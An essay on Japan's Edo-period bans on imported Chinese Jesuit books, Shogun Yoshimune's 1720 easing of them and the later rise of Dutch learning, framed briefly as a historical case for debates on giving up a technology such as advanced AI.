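# Yoshimune's 1720 easing of Japan's ban on Western books, and what it shows about giving up a technology

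## How Japan inspected and banned foreign books before 1720

In 1720 Tokugawa Yoshimune, the shogun or military ruler of Japan, relaxed a rule on imported books. Chinese works that mentioned Christianity in passing could now enter the country, but works that taught it stayed illegal. The episode matters to people who debate whether humanity could give up advanced AI, because it looks like a ruler easing a restriction on useful knowledge once he saw its drawbacks. They use the word "relinquishment" for choosing not to develop or use a technology because it seems too dangerous. How well the episode fits that idea depends on what Japan had forbidden in the previous ninety years.

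The shogunate, the military government of the Tokugawa family, ruled Japan from Edo (now Tokyo) between 1603 and 1868. Its founder, Ieyasu, at first tolerated Catholic missionaries for the sake of foreign trade, then outlawed Christianity in 1612, largely for political reasons. According to an overview from the Association for Asian Studies, by 1585 Portuguese traders and missionaries had fortified the port of Nagasaki and were courting regional lords in the hope of converting their followers. Japan's rulers had already spent years putting down Buddhist movements with political ambitions, and did not want to face a foreign one.

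*Woodblock Printed Books from the Qing Court in the Nagasaki Trade* (Zhang, 2018) summarises a series of decrees between 1633 and 1641 that stopped Japanese people from travelling abroad and ended trade with Portugal and Spain. Historians call these rules the seclusion policy, or *sakoku* ("closed country"), a word that came into use only around 1800. The name is an exaggeration, because trade with Korea and China continued, and the Dutch, who promised not to preach, kept a post on Deshima, a man-made island in Nagasaki harbour. Officials were wary even of the Dutch. In 1640, according to the National Diet Library's *Tracing the History*, they ordered the Dutch to destroy an earlier trading post, on the pretext that a warehouse there bore a date in the Christian era.

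### The rule of 1630

Educated Japanese could read classical Chinese, so European ideas reached them most easily through Chinese books. In China, Jesuit missionaries and their Chinese colleagues were writing and translating works on religion and science. Matteo Ricci (1552–1610), the best known of the missionaries, translated Euclid's *Elements* into Chinese with the scholar Xu Guangqi. In 1630 the shogunate banned the import of 32 titles by Ricci and other Europeans, along with any other book intended to spread Christianity. Booksellers could still trade in works that merely contained a passage on Christianity or described the customs of Christian countries.

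The original list does not survive. Historians rely mainly on a copy that the shogunal librarian Kondō Seisai made from the inspectors' files in the early nineteenth century, and on an 1841 manuscript from the inspectors' office. The figure of 32 is approximate because the copyists made mistakes. The historian Ōba notes in *Sino-Japanese Relations in the Edo Period* that one "title" in several versions is a Chinese expression for introducing an itemised list, and that another may be two titles run together.

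The list begins with the *Tianxue chuhan* ("First Collection of Heavenly Learning"), a set of 20 Jesuit works edited by Li Zhizao, a Chinese convert. *江户幕府禁止输入部分汉籍及其政策 1630-1720* (Sakanishi 2018), the Chinese translation of a 1937 English article, counts only seven works on Christianity in the collection, among them a catechism by Ricci, a treatise on the soul and a guide to overcoming the seven deadly sins. The other 13 deal with mathematics, astronomy, geography and similar subjects, though that count must include Ricci's essay *On Friendship*, which leaves 12 on science. The scientific works included Euclid, manuals of surveying and arithmetic, a description of Western hydraulics, a geography of the world, and a short astronomy that reported Galileo's observations with the newly invented telescope. Sakanishi classes the list's 12 titles from outside the collection as doctrine or defences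 of the faith, although one of them was a Chinese version of Aesop's fables.

Roughly four in ten of the forbidden titles had no religious subject. Nakamura's (中村) 1926 study *江戸幕府の禁書政策* argues that the shogunate banned these books because of who wrote them, not because it objected to Western science itself. Missionaries used science to win converts, and some of their scientific books openly promoted Christianity. The preface to the short astronomy book, for example, praises the religion at length. Nakamura compares the ban to the Japanese proverb about hating a monk so much that one hates his robe. Two exceptions support this reading, since officials who objected to the science itself would probably not have allowed them. In 1639 officials let the same astronomy book into the country for sale, and in 1712 they admitted the hydraulics text when it arrived inside a Chinese encyclopedia of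 farming.

### How a book travelled from ship to shop

The first inspectors were priests. The shogunate opened the Shuntoku temple in Nagasaki in 1630, and its chief priest read incoming Chinese books. Mukai Genshō, a Confucian physician who knew astronomy and herbal medicine, joined him in 1639. By 1664 at the latest, the work had a formal office, the Inspectorate of Books, under the magistrate who ran Nagasaki for the shogunate. Ōba notes that Genshō also picked out the most useful arrivals for the shogun's library in Edo. The office therefore found books for the shogunate to buy as well as keeping dangerous ones out, and its members pledged each year to report rare books along with works on Christian or military matters.

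Most ships carried no books for the inspectors to check. In the cargo registers for 1711, Ōba found books on only six of the 54 Chinese ships that reached Nagasaki, but one of the six carried 93 crates of books.

According to Sakanishi, port officials counted the books and handed them to the inspectors, who counted them again, read each work, and drew up a catalogue with a summary of the contents. The catalogue went to Edo, where the shogun's librarians marked what the government wanted. After the government had bought its share, booksellers bid for the rest at auction. For each work, an inspector signed a statement that it had nothing to do with the teaching of Jesus, and accepted the punishment of Japan's gods if he had missed anything. He was also responsible for missing pages and printing faults, and if the shogunate bought a defective copy, he had to write to Edo and ask whether he should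 resign. A shipload of books could wait in Nagasaki for three years or more.

When an inspector found something suspicious, he sent the magistrate an outline of the book and the offending passages. The magistrate questioned the merchants and could refer the matter to the senior councillors, the shogun's chief ministers. Officials might black out the passages with ink and send the book back to China, return it untouched, tear it up, or burn it. They could also send a ship home with its cargo unsold and ban its captain from returning, which gave Chinese merchants a strong reason to check what they loaded.

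According to Miura Baien, an eighteenth-century scholar, the rule of thumb was to ink out descriptions of Christian customs and burn books that contained Christian doctrine. Sakanishi found that practice was less consistent. Inspectors sent back one poetry anthology in 1702, and officials burned the same anthology in 1711.

### The discovery of 1685 and the bans that followed

For half a century the inspectors seem to have kept more or less to the 1630 rule. In 1685 a ship from Nanjing brought the *Huan you quan*, a Chinese version of Aristotle's *On the Heavens* by the Portuguese Jesuit Francisco Furtado. According to Sakanishi, the book had already passed inspection and gone to a merchant when Mukai Gensei, Genshō's son, noticed that it argued for Christianity. Officials burned its six volumes in front of the people involved, banned the owner and two captains from Japan, and sent the ship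 home with its entire cargo, including goods already sold.

For his find, Gensei received thirty sacks of rice, a stipend for two persons and the rank of hereditary retainer, and the post of inspector passed down in his family from then on. Ōba suspects that this reward is the hidden reason Gensei became so severe. That is a guess, but a reasonable one, because finding a banned book had brought him rank and income, and missing one could bring disgrace.

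By 1712 the inspectors had added sixteen titles to the index, counting the *Huan you quan*. Most were ordinary Chinese works that touched on Christianity or Europe in a line or two. Nakamura lists the words that were enough to stop a book, among them "Europe", "Western Ocean", "Jesus" and Ricci's name. These cases, from the inspectors' records as Nakamura and Ōba report them, give an idea of the standard:

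| Year | Book | Objection | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1699 | *Sancai fami* | Cited Western arithmetic and a banned work on projecting the heavens | Inked, sent back |
| 1700 | *Chan zhen yishi*, a popular novel | Contained the word *tianzhu*, "lord of heaven" | Inked, sent back |
| 1701 | *Fangcheng lun*, on mathematics | Named Westerners and banned books | Inked, sent back |
| 1702 | *Mingjia shi guan*, an anthology of poetry | Included a Chinese writer's poem to a Jesuit | Sent back whole |
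| 1703 | *Tan Xuezhai ji*, collected writings | Mentioned Jesus in a piece about a chiming clock | Sent back whole |

The novel is the oddest case. *Tianzhu* was the Jesuits' Chinese term for God, but Nakamura says that in the novel it did not refer to the Christian God.

The inspectors' own register, which Ōba reproduces, has 17 entries for 1685 to 1712, covering sixteen works, one of which arrived twice. Officials destroyed the book in four cases, tore it up in one, inked out passages and sent it back in ten, and returned it unaltered in two. Sakanishi writes that officials burned all sixteen works, but the register is better evidence. Returning books instead of destroying them did not help Japanese readers, because even the inked books went back to China.

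More books may have been banned. Baien listed 19 further titles, many of them Chinese county gazetteers, which were local histories and descriptions that often mentioned a church or a missionary. Sakanishi accepts these titles and counts 67 or 68 banned works in total. Nakamura is less sure because solid records are lacking. The shogunate does not seem to have announced the later bans to the public. They took effect at the dock in Nagasaki, and Nakamura thinks that even other officials knew little about them.

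The 1630 rule had expressly allowed books with passages on Christianity, but after 1685 inspectors could reject a book for a single word about it. The practice of rejecting books for passing mentions was only 35 years old when Yoshimune dropped it in 1720, whereas the ban on Jesuit science dated from 1630.

### The guidebook to Beijing, 1695

The case that Ōba reconstructs day by day began with the *Dijing jingwu lüe* ("Views of the Imperial Capital"), a 1635 guide to the sights of Beijing. It had one chapter on the city's Catholic church and another on Ricci's grave.

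The book reached Nagasaki early in 1695 on a ship from Nanjing. Late on the sixteenth day of the third lunar month, after the inspectors had reported the two chapters, the magistrate sent three interpreters to the Chinese quarter to question the captain, the ship's clerk and the crew in secret. By morning the interpreters had handed in translated statements. Officials confined the crew to quarters, cut them off from other ships, and apparently made them tread on a Christian image, the usual test for hidden believers. They also told the priests of two local temples not to use the gifts the ship had brought. On the eighteenth, twenty other ships received permission to trade, but this one had to wait. Three days later, 36 servants and sailors gave evidence.

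Meanwhile, the assistant inspectors and the senior interpreters read the book. The assistant inspectors wrote that it did not mention Jesus outside the two chapters. The English version of Ōba is unclear at the key point in their memorandum, but in Sakanishi's rendering they say that the author meant to record customs, places and people, not to preach or urge anyone to convert. The senior interpreters also found no encouragement of Christianity at all, and observed that Chinese authors wrote local descriptions of this kind everywhere.

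The senior councillors in Edo disputed none of this, and accepted that the owner had looked only at the title and had carelessly brought the book in. But because it mentioned the founder of Christianity, its doctrines and the deeds of its followers, they ordered the magistrate to burn it in front of the Chinese. On the third day of the fifth month, he read the judgment to 46 of the Chinese. It barred the book's owner and the captain from Japan for good, and the ship sailed that day. The inquiry had taken about six and a half weeks. The readers best placed to judge the guidebook had found it harmless, but their opinion made no difference because the test was now whether a book mentioned Christianity.

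### What got through

Banned books circulated despite the ban, most visibly the scientific ones. Around 1715 Arai Hakuseki, a scholar and adviser to the shogunate, wrote that the Jesuit geography of the world was circulating very widely in manuscript. Mathematicians and other scholars were sharing the books on arithmetic, surveying and right-angled triangles, and kept quiet about it because they knew the books were illegal. Hakuseki's account is credible because he supported the ban and had no reason to exaggerate its failure.

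Religious works also survived, in smaller numbers. In the 1960s Ōba came across an old catalogue entry for a manuscript of the *Qike*, the Jesuit guide to the seven deadly sins, under the coded title *Yi liu shi xiong* ("one, six, ten, elder brother"). One and six make seven (*qi*), and the character for "ten" written above the one for "elder brother" forms *ke*. The date of the copy is unknown. Ricci's essay on friendship entered Japan openly in 1710, as part of a larger collection that the inspectors passed.

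Still, Ōba rarely found the *Tianxue chuhan* when he searched the old libraries of the shogun and various lords, so he concludes that the policy was rather effective. Both observations can be true, because a few specialists had hand copies of the books they most wanted, while hardly anyone had the printed set.

Some scholars objected to the policy itself. During the Kyōhō era (1716–1736), possibly just after the 1720 order, a retainer of the Owari domain obtained one of Ricci's banned dialogues and passed it to Ogyū Sorai, the leading Confucian thinker of the day. Sorai copied out the Christian material and added a note. He wrote that Christianity might hide something evil under a peaceful surface, as people said, but that nobody could tell without the books, and he blamed the authorities for this. He later proposed that the government let scholars read the confiscated books in its storehouses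 and judge whether Christianity was harmful. He objected to people's ignorance of the religion and did not argue that Japan was missing useful science.

Hakuseki defended the ban, citing a Chinese scholar who counted Christianity among the causes of the fall of the Ming dynasty in 1644. He thought the danger justified Japan's strictness. But Nakamura quotes another passage in which Hakuseki doubts that such books could do much harm to true teaching, and concedes only that people's love of novelty might call for some caution.

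### Were Dutch books illegal?

Neither Sakanishi nor Nakamura describes a ban on Dutch works of science or medicine, although popular accounts often say that Japan banned all Western books until 1720, or that Yoshimune's order lifted a ban on Dutch ones. The two historians differ somewhat on the law. Sakanishi states that the 1630 rule covered Christian books in Western languages as well as in Chinese. Nakamura holds that the shogunate never prohibited Western-language books and that its book policy was always about Chinese imports. The difference is smaller than it looks, because even on Sakanishi's reading the rule covered only Christian books, and a Dutch Bible would have been dangerous to own anyway, since Christianity itself was a crime.

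Sugita Genpaku, a physician who helped translate a Dutch anatomy book in the 1770s, claimed in his memoirs that even the official interpreters in Nagasaki had once not been allowed to read Dutch. Nakamura rejects this, citing the interpreters' own regulations. In an oath of 1671 they promised to translate Dutch writing faithfully, and rules of 1715 list reading and writing Dutch among their duties. De Groot (2005), in a thesis on the study of Dutch in Japan, also finds Genpaku's memoirs unreliable on historical facts, and concludes that Dutch study began more than a century before Genpaku's translation.

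Officials even ordered books from the Dutch. Michel (2011), in *平田長太夫の阿蘭陀流外科修業証書とその背景について*, reports that Japanese orders for medicines, seeds, instruments and books rose sharply after Caspar Schamberger, a German surgeon who worked for the Dutch in Japan from 1649 to 1651, spent ten months in Edo. The shogunal official Inoue Masashige keenly promoted this Western knowledge. Hasegawa (1969), in *井上筑後守政重の海外知識について*, records that the shogunate had put Inoue in charge of suppressing Christianity in 1640, so he would have been the most likely person to enforce any general ban on Western books.

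Most people in Japan could not read Dutch books because they did not know the language. After the expulsion of the missionaries, the few Japanese who had learned to read European script died out or let the skill lapse, and Nakamura supposes that others avoided it for fear of suspicion. That left the interpreters, who probably needed the magistrate's approval to obtain a book from the Dutch. At least one of them, Motoki Ryōi, wrote a work based on a Dutch anatomy around the end of the seventeenth century. Nakamura concludes that Dutch books were as inaccessible to everyone else in Japan as banned books were.

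## What the 1720 order changed, and why Yoshimune issued it

Tokugawa Yoshimune, who reversed the inspectors' stricter practice, became shogun in 1716, after his predecessor died at the age of seven. He came from a branch of the Tokugawa family and, according to Encyclopedia.com's entry *Tokugawa Yoshimune*, had already successfully reformed his own domain. As shogun, he tried similar measures on the whole country in the Kyōhō reforms, which included thrift, new farmland, sounder coinage and a revival of martial training among the samurai. EBSCO's *Japan Lifts Ban on Foreign Books* adds that he encouraged *jitsugaku* ("useful learning"), or knowledge with practical applications.

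### The text of the order

The order is short. In the Japanese wording that Nakamura quotes, it allows books that mention Christianity without promoting it to be imported not only for the shogunate's own use but also to circulate among the public. The version Ōba gives first states that, until then, the slightest mention had been enough for a complete ban. Neither version gives a reason or mentions science, medicine or the calendar.

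Nakamura thinks the order differed little in spirit from the rule of 1630, and to that extent Yoshimune only undid what the inspectors had done since 1685. But the 1630 list had banned good and bad Jesuit books alike, and officials now judged these by their contents too. This was the real change, because Ricci's translation of Euclid had been illegal for ninety years, even when the inspectors were most relaxed.

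### The nineteen released titles

The inspectors' files list 19 titles that became legal. Twelve came from the *Tianxue chuhan*, the Jesuit collection at the head of the 1630 list. They were Euclid's *Elements*, another work on geometry, one on arithmetic, two on surveying, one on right-angled triangles, three on astronomy and its instruments, one on hydraulics, one on world geography, and Ricci's essay on friendship. Officials had already let three of these into the country, so even for these books the order was not a complete break with past practice.

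The other seven were ordinary Chinese works that inspectors had stopped after 1685. The objections, as Ōba and Sakanishi report them, were slight:

| Book | First stopped | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| *Fujian tongzhi*, a provincial gazetteer | 1686 | Mentioned Catholics in the province |
| *Xitang quanji*, collected works | 1696 | Included poems by Europeans |
| *Sancai fami* | 1699 | Cited Western arithmetic |
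| *Xihu zhi*, a gazetteer of West Lake | 1699 | Mentioned Christianity in a section on a pavilion |
| *Tan Youxia heji*, collected writings | 1701 | Repeated hearsay about Christianity |
| *Zengding guangyu ji*, a geography | 1710 | Referred to a church |
| *Jianhu ji* | 1712 | Mentioned Ricci |

Works of Christian doctrine remained illegal, as the order intended, but so did some books that its wording should have allowed. One was the only other scientific work in the *Tianxue chuhan*, a treatise on the gnomon, the upright rod whose shadow astronomers measure to find the height of the sun. In a note that Nakamura quotes, the inspectors acknowledged that it contained nothing to promote Christianity, but they found no record that anyone had permitted its sale. Another was the Beijing guidebook of 1695. When a merchant brought it again in 1799, officials inked out the passages and sent it back.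 Nakamura suspects that they disliked its praise of Ricci's character and learning.

Sakanishi counts 22 such harmless works that stayed on the index, and does not know why. Nakamura, however, supposes that after 1720 inspectors let in nearly all the gazetteers and similar books that Miura Baien had listed as banned. He also notes that two later writers include the poetry anthology of 1702 among the freed books, although it is missing from the official list. Inspectors may have cleared old titles one at a time, as copies turned up. They burned the Fujian gazetteer in 1686 and passed it in 1726, and an inspector's report of 1771 describes ten of the Jesuit works as having come in "gradually" since 1720. If so, a title would have stayed on the list when no ship brought a copy or nobody could find a precedent for it.

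Some of the permissions did not last. Officials banned the world geography again in 1795. In 1805 they censored the *Jianhu ji* with ink and returned it, though they allowed it on sale in 1837. When a ship brought the whole *Tianxue chuhan* in 1771, they sent back even the legal parts. Still, the penalties were much lighter than before. The owner of that set was only reprimanded, and Ōba finds no case after 1720 in which a ship was sent home with its full cargo because of a book. New bans were also very rare. The clearest case in the files is a Chinese life of Muhammad, which an inspector condemned in 1841, either because he took Islam for a forbidden doctrine or because something in the book reminded him of Christianity.

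### An order that few people heard about

The shogunate did not publish the order. According to Nakamura, it usually took great trouble to publicize prohibitions, but when it relaxed one, it told only the officials concerned and left everyone else to find out from what happened. About fifty years later, the Kyoto booksellers' association printed a list of banned books that still included titles Yoshimune had freed. In 1828 the Osaka authorities, alarmed by the discovery of a group of Christians, showed booksellers the same list of 38 forbidden titles that their predecessors had issued in 1698. Nakamura therefore doubts that the freed books spread very far. He thinks the order mattered more for newly arriving books, which inspectors would once have stopped but now let through.

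This secrecy probably helps explain why reference works disagree about the date. The Encyclopedia.com entry gives 1725. On Samurai Archives, an online wiki on Japanese history, the page *1722* gives that year for the end of the ban on foreign books, while the page *1720* dates the shogunate's lifting of it for "certain types" of books two years earlier. The National Diet Library's *Chronological Table* lists the "eased embargo" under the reforms that began in 1716. Without a public proclamation to cite, a writer can easily pick the year the reforms began or a year when a notable book arrived. The reliable date is 1720, because it comes from the inspectors' own records.

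The order covered only Chinese books, but some accounts describe it as a general lifting of the ban. EBSCO, for instance, says Dutch books also entered under the new policy. According to Nakamura, officials came to tolerate a wider trade in Dutch books from the 1740s onwards without ever issuing a rule to permit it, and later writers seem to have treated this slow change as part of the 1720 order.

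### The shogun and the calendar

The usual explanation for the order is Yoshimune's interest in the calendar. He made astronomical instruments himself and kept the mathematician Takebe Katahiro as an adviser. In the Chinese tradition that educated Japanese had absorbed, a ruler's duties included observing the heavens and telling the people the correct seasons.

Hayashi (林), in *徳川将軍と改暦* ("The Tokugawa shoguns and calendar reform"), describes how the shogunate took on this duty. In 1673 Shibukawa Harumi, a professional player of the board game go and a gifted astronomer, petitioned the shogun to replace the calendar, which Japan had used since 862. He argued that a correct calendar would bring better harvests and a more prosperous people, and that correcting it was a weighty matter for kings. He included a list of predicted eclipses so that the shogun's ministers could check his method. They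 lost interest in 1675, when he got a solar eclipse wrong. A later shogun, Tsunayoshi, revived the project, and the new calendar came into force in 1685. Tsunayoshi made Harumi the shogunate's first official astronomer. When Harumi reported strange events in the sky, Tsunayoshi had a priest pray to ward off the misfortune they foretold.

The post of astronomer was hereditary, which worked badly for a job that required difficult calculation. Harumi and his son both died in 1715, and the post passed to a nephew who had trained as a go player, knew no astronomy and was often ill. The shogunate assigned a low-ranking samurai called Ikai to help him with the yearly calendar. So when Yoshimune began to doubt the calendar's accuracy, he had hardly anyone in his own service to ask. According to Nakamura, Yoshimune asked Ikai, who gave no clear answer, and then Takebe, who could not satisfy him either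 but recommended Nakane Genkei, a mathematician in Kyoto.

### Did Nakane persuade him?

The shogunate's official chronicle describes what happened next. Yoshimune liked Nakane's answers and told him to translate the *Lisuan quanshu*, a large Chinese work on calendar calculation by Mei Wending that drew on Western astronomy. Nakane reported that the book was an abridgement and that he could not explain it fully without the original. Inspectors had previously kept the original out because its title contained the word "Western", but Yoshimune ordered the magistrate in Nagasaki to get it, and it arrived. Nakane then told Yoshimune that there were very few works to help a student of the calendar, because officials in Nagasaki burned every book that contained the words "Lord of Heaven" or Ricci's name. He said that if the shogun wanted Japanese calendar science to become exact, he should begin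 by relaxing the ban.

The dates make it hard to accept the plea as a cause of the order, though Nakamura and Sakanishi both do, together with Yoshimune's own love of learning. Kobayashi (小林, 2012), in *中根元圭の研究 (I)*, a study of Nakane's life, finds that Nakane received the task of annotating and translating the *Lisuan quanshu* in November 1726, after the book had come from China and six years after the order. The National Diet Library also dates the book's introduction to 1726, and the completed Japanese version to 1733. Nakane also seems to have met the shogun too late to have influenced the order, since a postscript to one of his books dates his first audience to 1721.

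Part of the story may still be true. The postscript dates from 1769, and its author had studied under Nakane's son, so 1721 could be wrong. Kobayashi also shows that Nakane was in touch with Takebe in 1720, when Takebe gave him a manuscript table for astronomical calculation. Nakane could have sent his advice to Yoshimune through Takebe. The words of the plea would fit that date quite well, because they describe the strict practice that the order ended, and would have made little sense in 1726. Perhaps the chronicle's compilers attached a real piece of advice to the wrong occasion. But this is only a guess, and Kobayashi writes only that Nakane is said to have recommended the easing. The details about the original are also doubtful. Sakanishi describes the *Lisuan quanshu* as based on a Dutch text, but the Chinese translator of that article notes that both this and the story about the word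 "Western" seem to be mistakes.

A rival account credits Nishikawa Joken, an astronomer and geographer who helped popularize European astronomy in Japan. Joken separated the observation of nature from questions of morality, which Confucian scholars usually treated together, and this made it easier to accept foreign astronomy without foreign beliefs. He lectured to Yoshimune on astronomy in 1720, shortly before the order. The timing therefore fits Joken much better than Nakane, and his ability to present Western astronomy as harmless to Japanese values would have helped the case for easing the ban. However, the evidence for his influence is mainly that the lectures came before the order, and neither Nakamura nor Sakanishi mentions him when explaining it.

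### Crops, medicines and law

Some writers see a broader motive. EBSCO presents the order as part of Yoshimune's policy of useful learning, along with his experimental farm, his promotion of sugarcane and sweet potatoes against famine, and his interest in European medicine. These projects show what kind of ruler he was, but they cannot show what he had in mind in 1720, because the farm dates from 1722 and he sent one of his doctors to consult Dutch physicians in 1724. Also, none of the 19 freed books was about medicine.

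The legal motive fits the timing of the order better. In a 1971 article, Ōba reports that Yoshimune began studying law soon after he became shogun in 1716, and collected rare copies of Japan's ancient codes. Ōba treats the easing of the book ban as the first step in a similar search for Chinese works. Yoshimune went on to buy many Chinese legal codes and geographical books. The one he valued most, the *Da Qing huidian*, or collected statutes of the Qing dynasty then ruling China, first reached Nagasaki in 1720. His interest in such books fits the presence of gazetteers and a geography among the freed titles, which an interest in the calendar would not explain. Gazetteers were useful because they recorded the people, mountains, forests and plants of each district, as the interpreters had pointed out in 1695. By Sakanishi's count, they made up over a third of the works that inspectors banned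 between 1685 and 1720.

### Two hundred questions about China

Yoshimune's appetite for information is clearest in the years after the order. Late in 1721 he sent the scholar Fukami Kudayū to Nagasaki with the copy of the Qing statutes. Fukami had grown up in the town, and his great-grandfather was Chinese. He stayed for five years, translating the statutes, finding books for the shogun and asking Chinese visitors about what he could not understand. According to a note in one manuscript, his first task was to investigate medicinal plants.

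One of the visitors was Zhu Peizhang, who came from Fujian in 1725. Ogyū Hokkei, a Confucian scholar in the shogun's service, drafted questions for him in Edo, and Fukami took down the answers. According to Ōba, the record contains about 200 questions in no particular order. They covered clothing, funerals, market regulations, the severity of punishments, the emperor's daily routine and the quality of his ministers. One was whether it was possible to attack "the other country" and gain territory. A separate document covers 21 points of law and government, beginning with disloyal or unfilial people and ending with the insane.

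The statutes were harder. Fukami's adviser on them was a merchant, Sun Fuzhai, who admitted in 1726 that the questions often embarrassed him because he had never worked in a government office. He offered to bring an uncle who had, and asked in return for a trading licence, which was valuable because only ships with one could do business in Nagasaki. Sun got his licence, but when he came back at the end of 1727 he brought Shen Xie'an, a scholar from Hangzhou, rather than his uncle. By then Fukami had returned to Edo. He had translated only part of the statutes, or at least only part survives. Yoshimune instead had Shen check Hokkei's edition of the Tang dynasty's legal code, in which Hokkei had already corrected 3,142 wrong characters. Shen received fifty pieces of silver and a trading licence of his own.

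Very little of this concerned Europe, because Yoshimune wanted to know how China governed itself, and Western science was just one of his several interests.

### How far the benefits explain the order

Yoshimune probably eased the ban because he wanted knowledge that it was keeping out. The calendar is the most likely single reason, and law and geography probably played some part. The record does not support the story that an expert persuaded the shogun to change the rule by showing him what a particular banned book could do. The story of Nakane comes closest to that, but its dates are wrong.

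Jesuit learning had already proved useful in Japan a generation earlier. When Harumi adapted Chinese methods for the calendar of 1685, he consulted Ricci's world map to work out how far Kyoto lay from China. Yet the inspectors became stricter that same year. Hakuseki also defended the ban, although he knew that mathematicians were using the forbidden books. Yoshimune set aside most of his predecessors' advisers when he took over in 1716, and though the books were no more useful by 1720 than before, Japan now had a shogun who cared about their usefulness.

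## How Dutch learning grew while the shogunate kept control

After easing the rule on Chinese books, Yoshimune had two scholars learn Dutch. They appear at the start of many histories of Dutch learning (*rangaku*), the study in Japan of European science and medicine, mainly through Dutch books. Interpreters in Nagasaki and physicians acting on their own initiative did most of the later work. Meanwhile, the shogunate kept inspecting books, and in 1828 and 1839 it arrested some of the leading people in the field.

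### Two books that nobody could read

The head of the Dutch trading post had given the shogunate a herbal by Rembert Dodoens in 1659 and a book on animals by Jan Jonston in 1663. According to the National Diet Library, both lay unused in the shogun's library because nobody there could read them. Yoshimune took an interest in them and ordered translations. He chose Aoki Kon'yō, a Confucian scholar who collected books for the library, and Noro Genjō, a physician who specialised in herbs.

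Noro worked mainly by questioning the physicians who accompanied the head of the Dutch post on his regular visits to Edo to pay his respects to the shogun. A National Diet Library catalogue entry records that Noro questioned them on eight of these visits between 1742 and 1750. His questions led to an abridged Japanese version of Dodoens's herbal, which had first appeared nearly two centuries earlier. Aoki wrote short works on the Dutch language and Dutch money. In 1769, the last year of his life, he taught some Dutch to a physician named Maeno Ryōtaku.

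In *Historiae naturalis Jana Jonstona*, Meyer treats as legend the story that Jonston's book started Dutch learning by fascinating the shogun. In any case, both books had been in Edo for about sixty years when Yoshimune issued the 1720 order, so the order did not make them available.

### The interpreters of Nagasaki

The official interpreters knew Dutch best. Horiuchi (2018), in *Was Meiji an absolute beginning for western science?*, puts their number at about fifty from the end of the seventeenth century to the middle of the nineteenth. They ranked as merchants, inherited their posts and dealt mostly with trade, though many taught Dutch medicine for extra money. They took up astronomy and geography only from the mid-eighteenth century, when political leaders wanted translations. Nakayama (2003), in *Japan*, a chapter of the *Cambridge History of Science*, adds that they did this work for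 feudal lords, who paid them well, and never meant to publish it.

In 1774 the interpreter Motoki Ryōei translated a Dutch handbook on globes, one of the earliest works in Japanese to explain Copernicus's theory that the earth moves round the sun. The Jesuit books in Chinese did not mention the theory, so easing the rules on Chinese books could not have brought it to Japan. Ryōei was nervous about the theory. He had learned that Galileo had been persecuted for defending Copernicus, and according to Nakayama he left the trial out of an early translation because it touched on Christianity.

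Shizuki Tadao (1760–1806), who also came from a family of interpreters, gave up his post early to study European books. He translated the work of John Keill, who had popularized Newton's physics, and finished his main book on it in 1802. Japanese had no words for concepts such as force, so he adapted terms from the *Book of Changes*, Buddhist writings and neo-Confucian philosophy. Newton's laws did not fully satisfy him, and he tried to ground them in yin and yang. *The Republic of Letters Comes to Nagasaki* describes him as almost certainly the best Japanese reader of Dutch in his day, so he had hardly anyone to ask for help. His translations received little recognition at the time.

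Shizuki's reading did not turn him against the seclusion policy either. When Russian ships began to appear off Japan in the late eighteenth century, some scholars proposed trading with Russia, but *Crisis, Continuity, and Change in Late 18th Century Japan* places him among those who wanted stricter isolation and stronger coastal defences.

### The dissection of 1771

In 1771 the physician Nakagawa Jun'an visited the inn where some Dutchmen were staying in Edo, and they showed him two illustrated anatomy books. One was the *Ontleedkundige Tafelen*, a Dutch version of a German textbook by Johann Adam Kulmus. Nakagawa's friend Sugita Genpaku could not read it. But the organs and bones in the plates looked very different from those in the medical books he knew, and he concluded that the artist must have drawn them from real bodies.

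That spring an official invited Genpaku to a dissection at an execution ground. The Japan Society's *I would like to read this book* prints his account. The body was that of a woman of about 50 who had committed a serious crime. Physicians left the cutting to members of an outcast group, and that day a man of 90 took the place of his sick grandson. He pointed out the heart, liver, gall bladder and stomach, and other parts he could not name but had found in every body he had opened. He said the doctors who came to watch had never asked about such parts. Genpaku and Maeno had brought the Dutch book, and they later used its plates to identify the unnamed parts as the main arteries and veins and the adrenal glands.

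The Dutch plates matched the body in everything the physicians compared. Old medical books described lungs with six lobes and two "auricles", and a liver with three lobes on the left and four on the right, but the physicians found no such divisions. The stomach and intestines also differed in shape and position from the traditional descriptions. Afterwards the physicians picked up some bleached bones from the ground, and these matched the plates too. On the way home, ashamed of how little they had known, they talked of translating the book without an interpreter from Nagasaki.

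Genpaku finished this memoir in 1815, more than forty years after the event, and historians have found errors in his account of the earlier history of Dutch studies. There is less reason to doubt him here, since Kulmus's plates were more accurate than the traditional charts.

### Translating with little Dutch

The group started work the next day. Maeno knew the most Dutch, because he had studied with interpreters in Nagasaki as well as with Aoki, but his vocabulary was small. The others could barely read the language, and they had no dictionary. They had to work out meanings much as a code-breaker does, though the plates presumably helped by showing what a passage was about. According to Japan Search, a Japanese cultural database, the work took three and a half years and 11 revisions.

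To shorten the task, the translators left out the notes, which filled more than half of the original. Maeno did most of the translating, and Genpaku then put the text into classical Chinese, which learned physicians all over Japan could read. When they lacked a word, they made one up, and their terms for nerve (*shinkei*), cartilage (*nankotsu*) and artery (*dōmyaku*) are still in use.

The translation of the chapter on the brain was poor. East Asian medicine attributed thought to *qi*, a vital energy that moved through the whole body, rather than to any single organ, and the translators had not looked inside the skull at the dissection. According to Nakayama, Genpaku often guessed or borrowed Buddhist terms for perception, and his confusion caused trouble for generations of medical students. Maeno refused to let the book name him as a translator, perhaps because he knew how imperfect the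 translation was.

Genpaku was also careful with the authorities. In 1773 the group issued a five-page preview to see how officials would react, and one of the shogun's physicians presented the finished book at the palace. With official approval, *Kaitai shinsho* ("New Book of Anatomy") came out in 1774, in four volumes of text and one of illustrations. It was the first full translation of a European scientific book to be published in Japan.

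### Why physicians believed it

Other physicians could check the book, which was part of its strength. Anyone who attended a dissection could compare the plates with the body, as Genpaku had done, and see which charts were right without knowing Dutch.

A change within Japanese medicine also helped Dutch learning grow. The Koihō school of physicians, who claimed to be returning to an older and simpler Chinese medicine, distrusted elaborate theory and preferred what they could see and touch. One of its leaders, Yamawaki Tōyō, held Japan's first officially approved dissection in 1754 and published his own chart of the organs. (EBSCO wrongly credits Genpaku's team with the first scientific dissections in Japan.) One of Yamawaki's pupils told Genpaku before 1771 that the traditional anatomy was false. Japanese physicians therefore already had their own reasons to question their textbooks, and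 the Dutch book gave them a better alternative.

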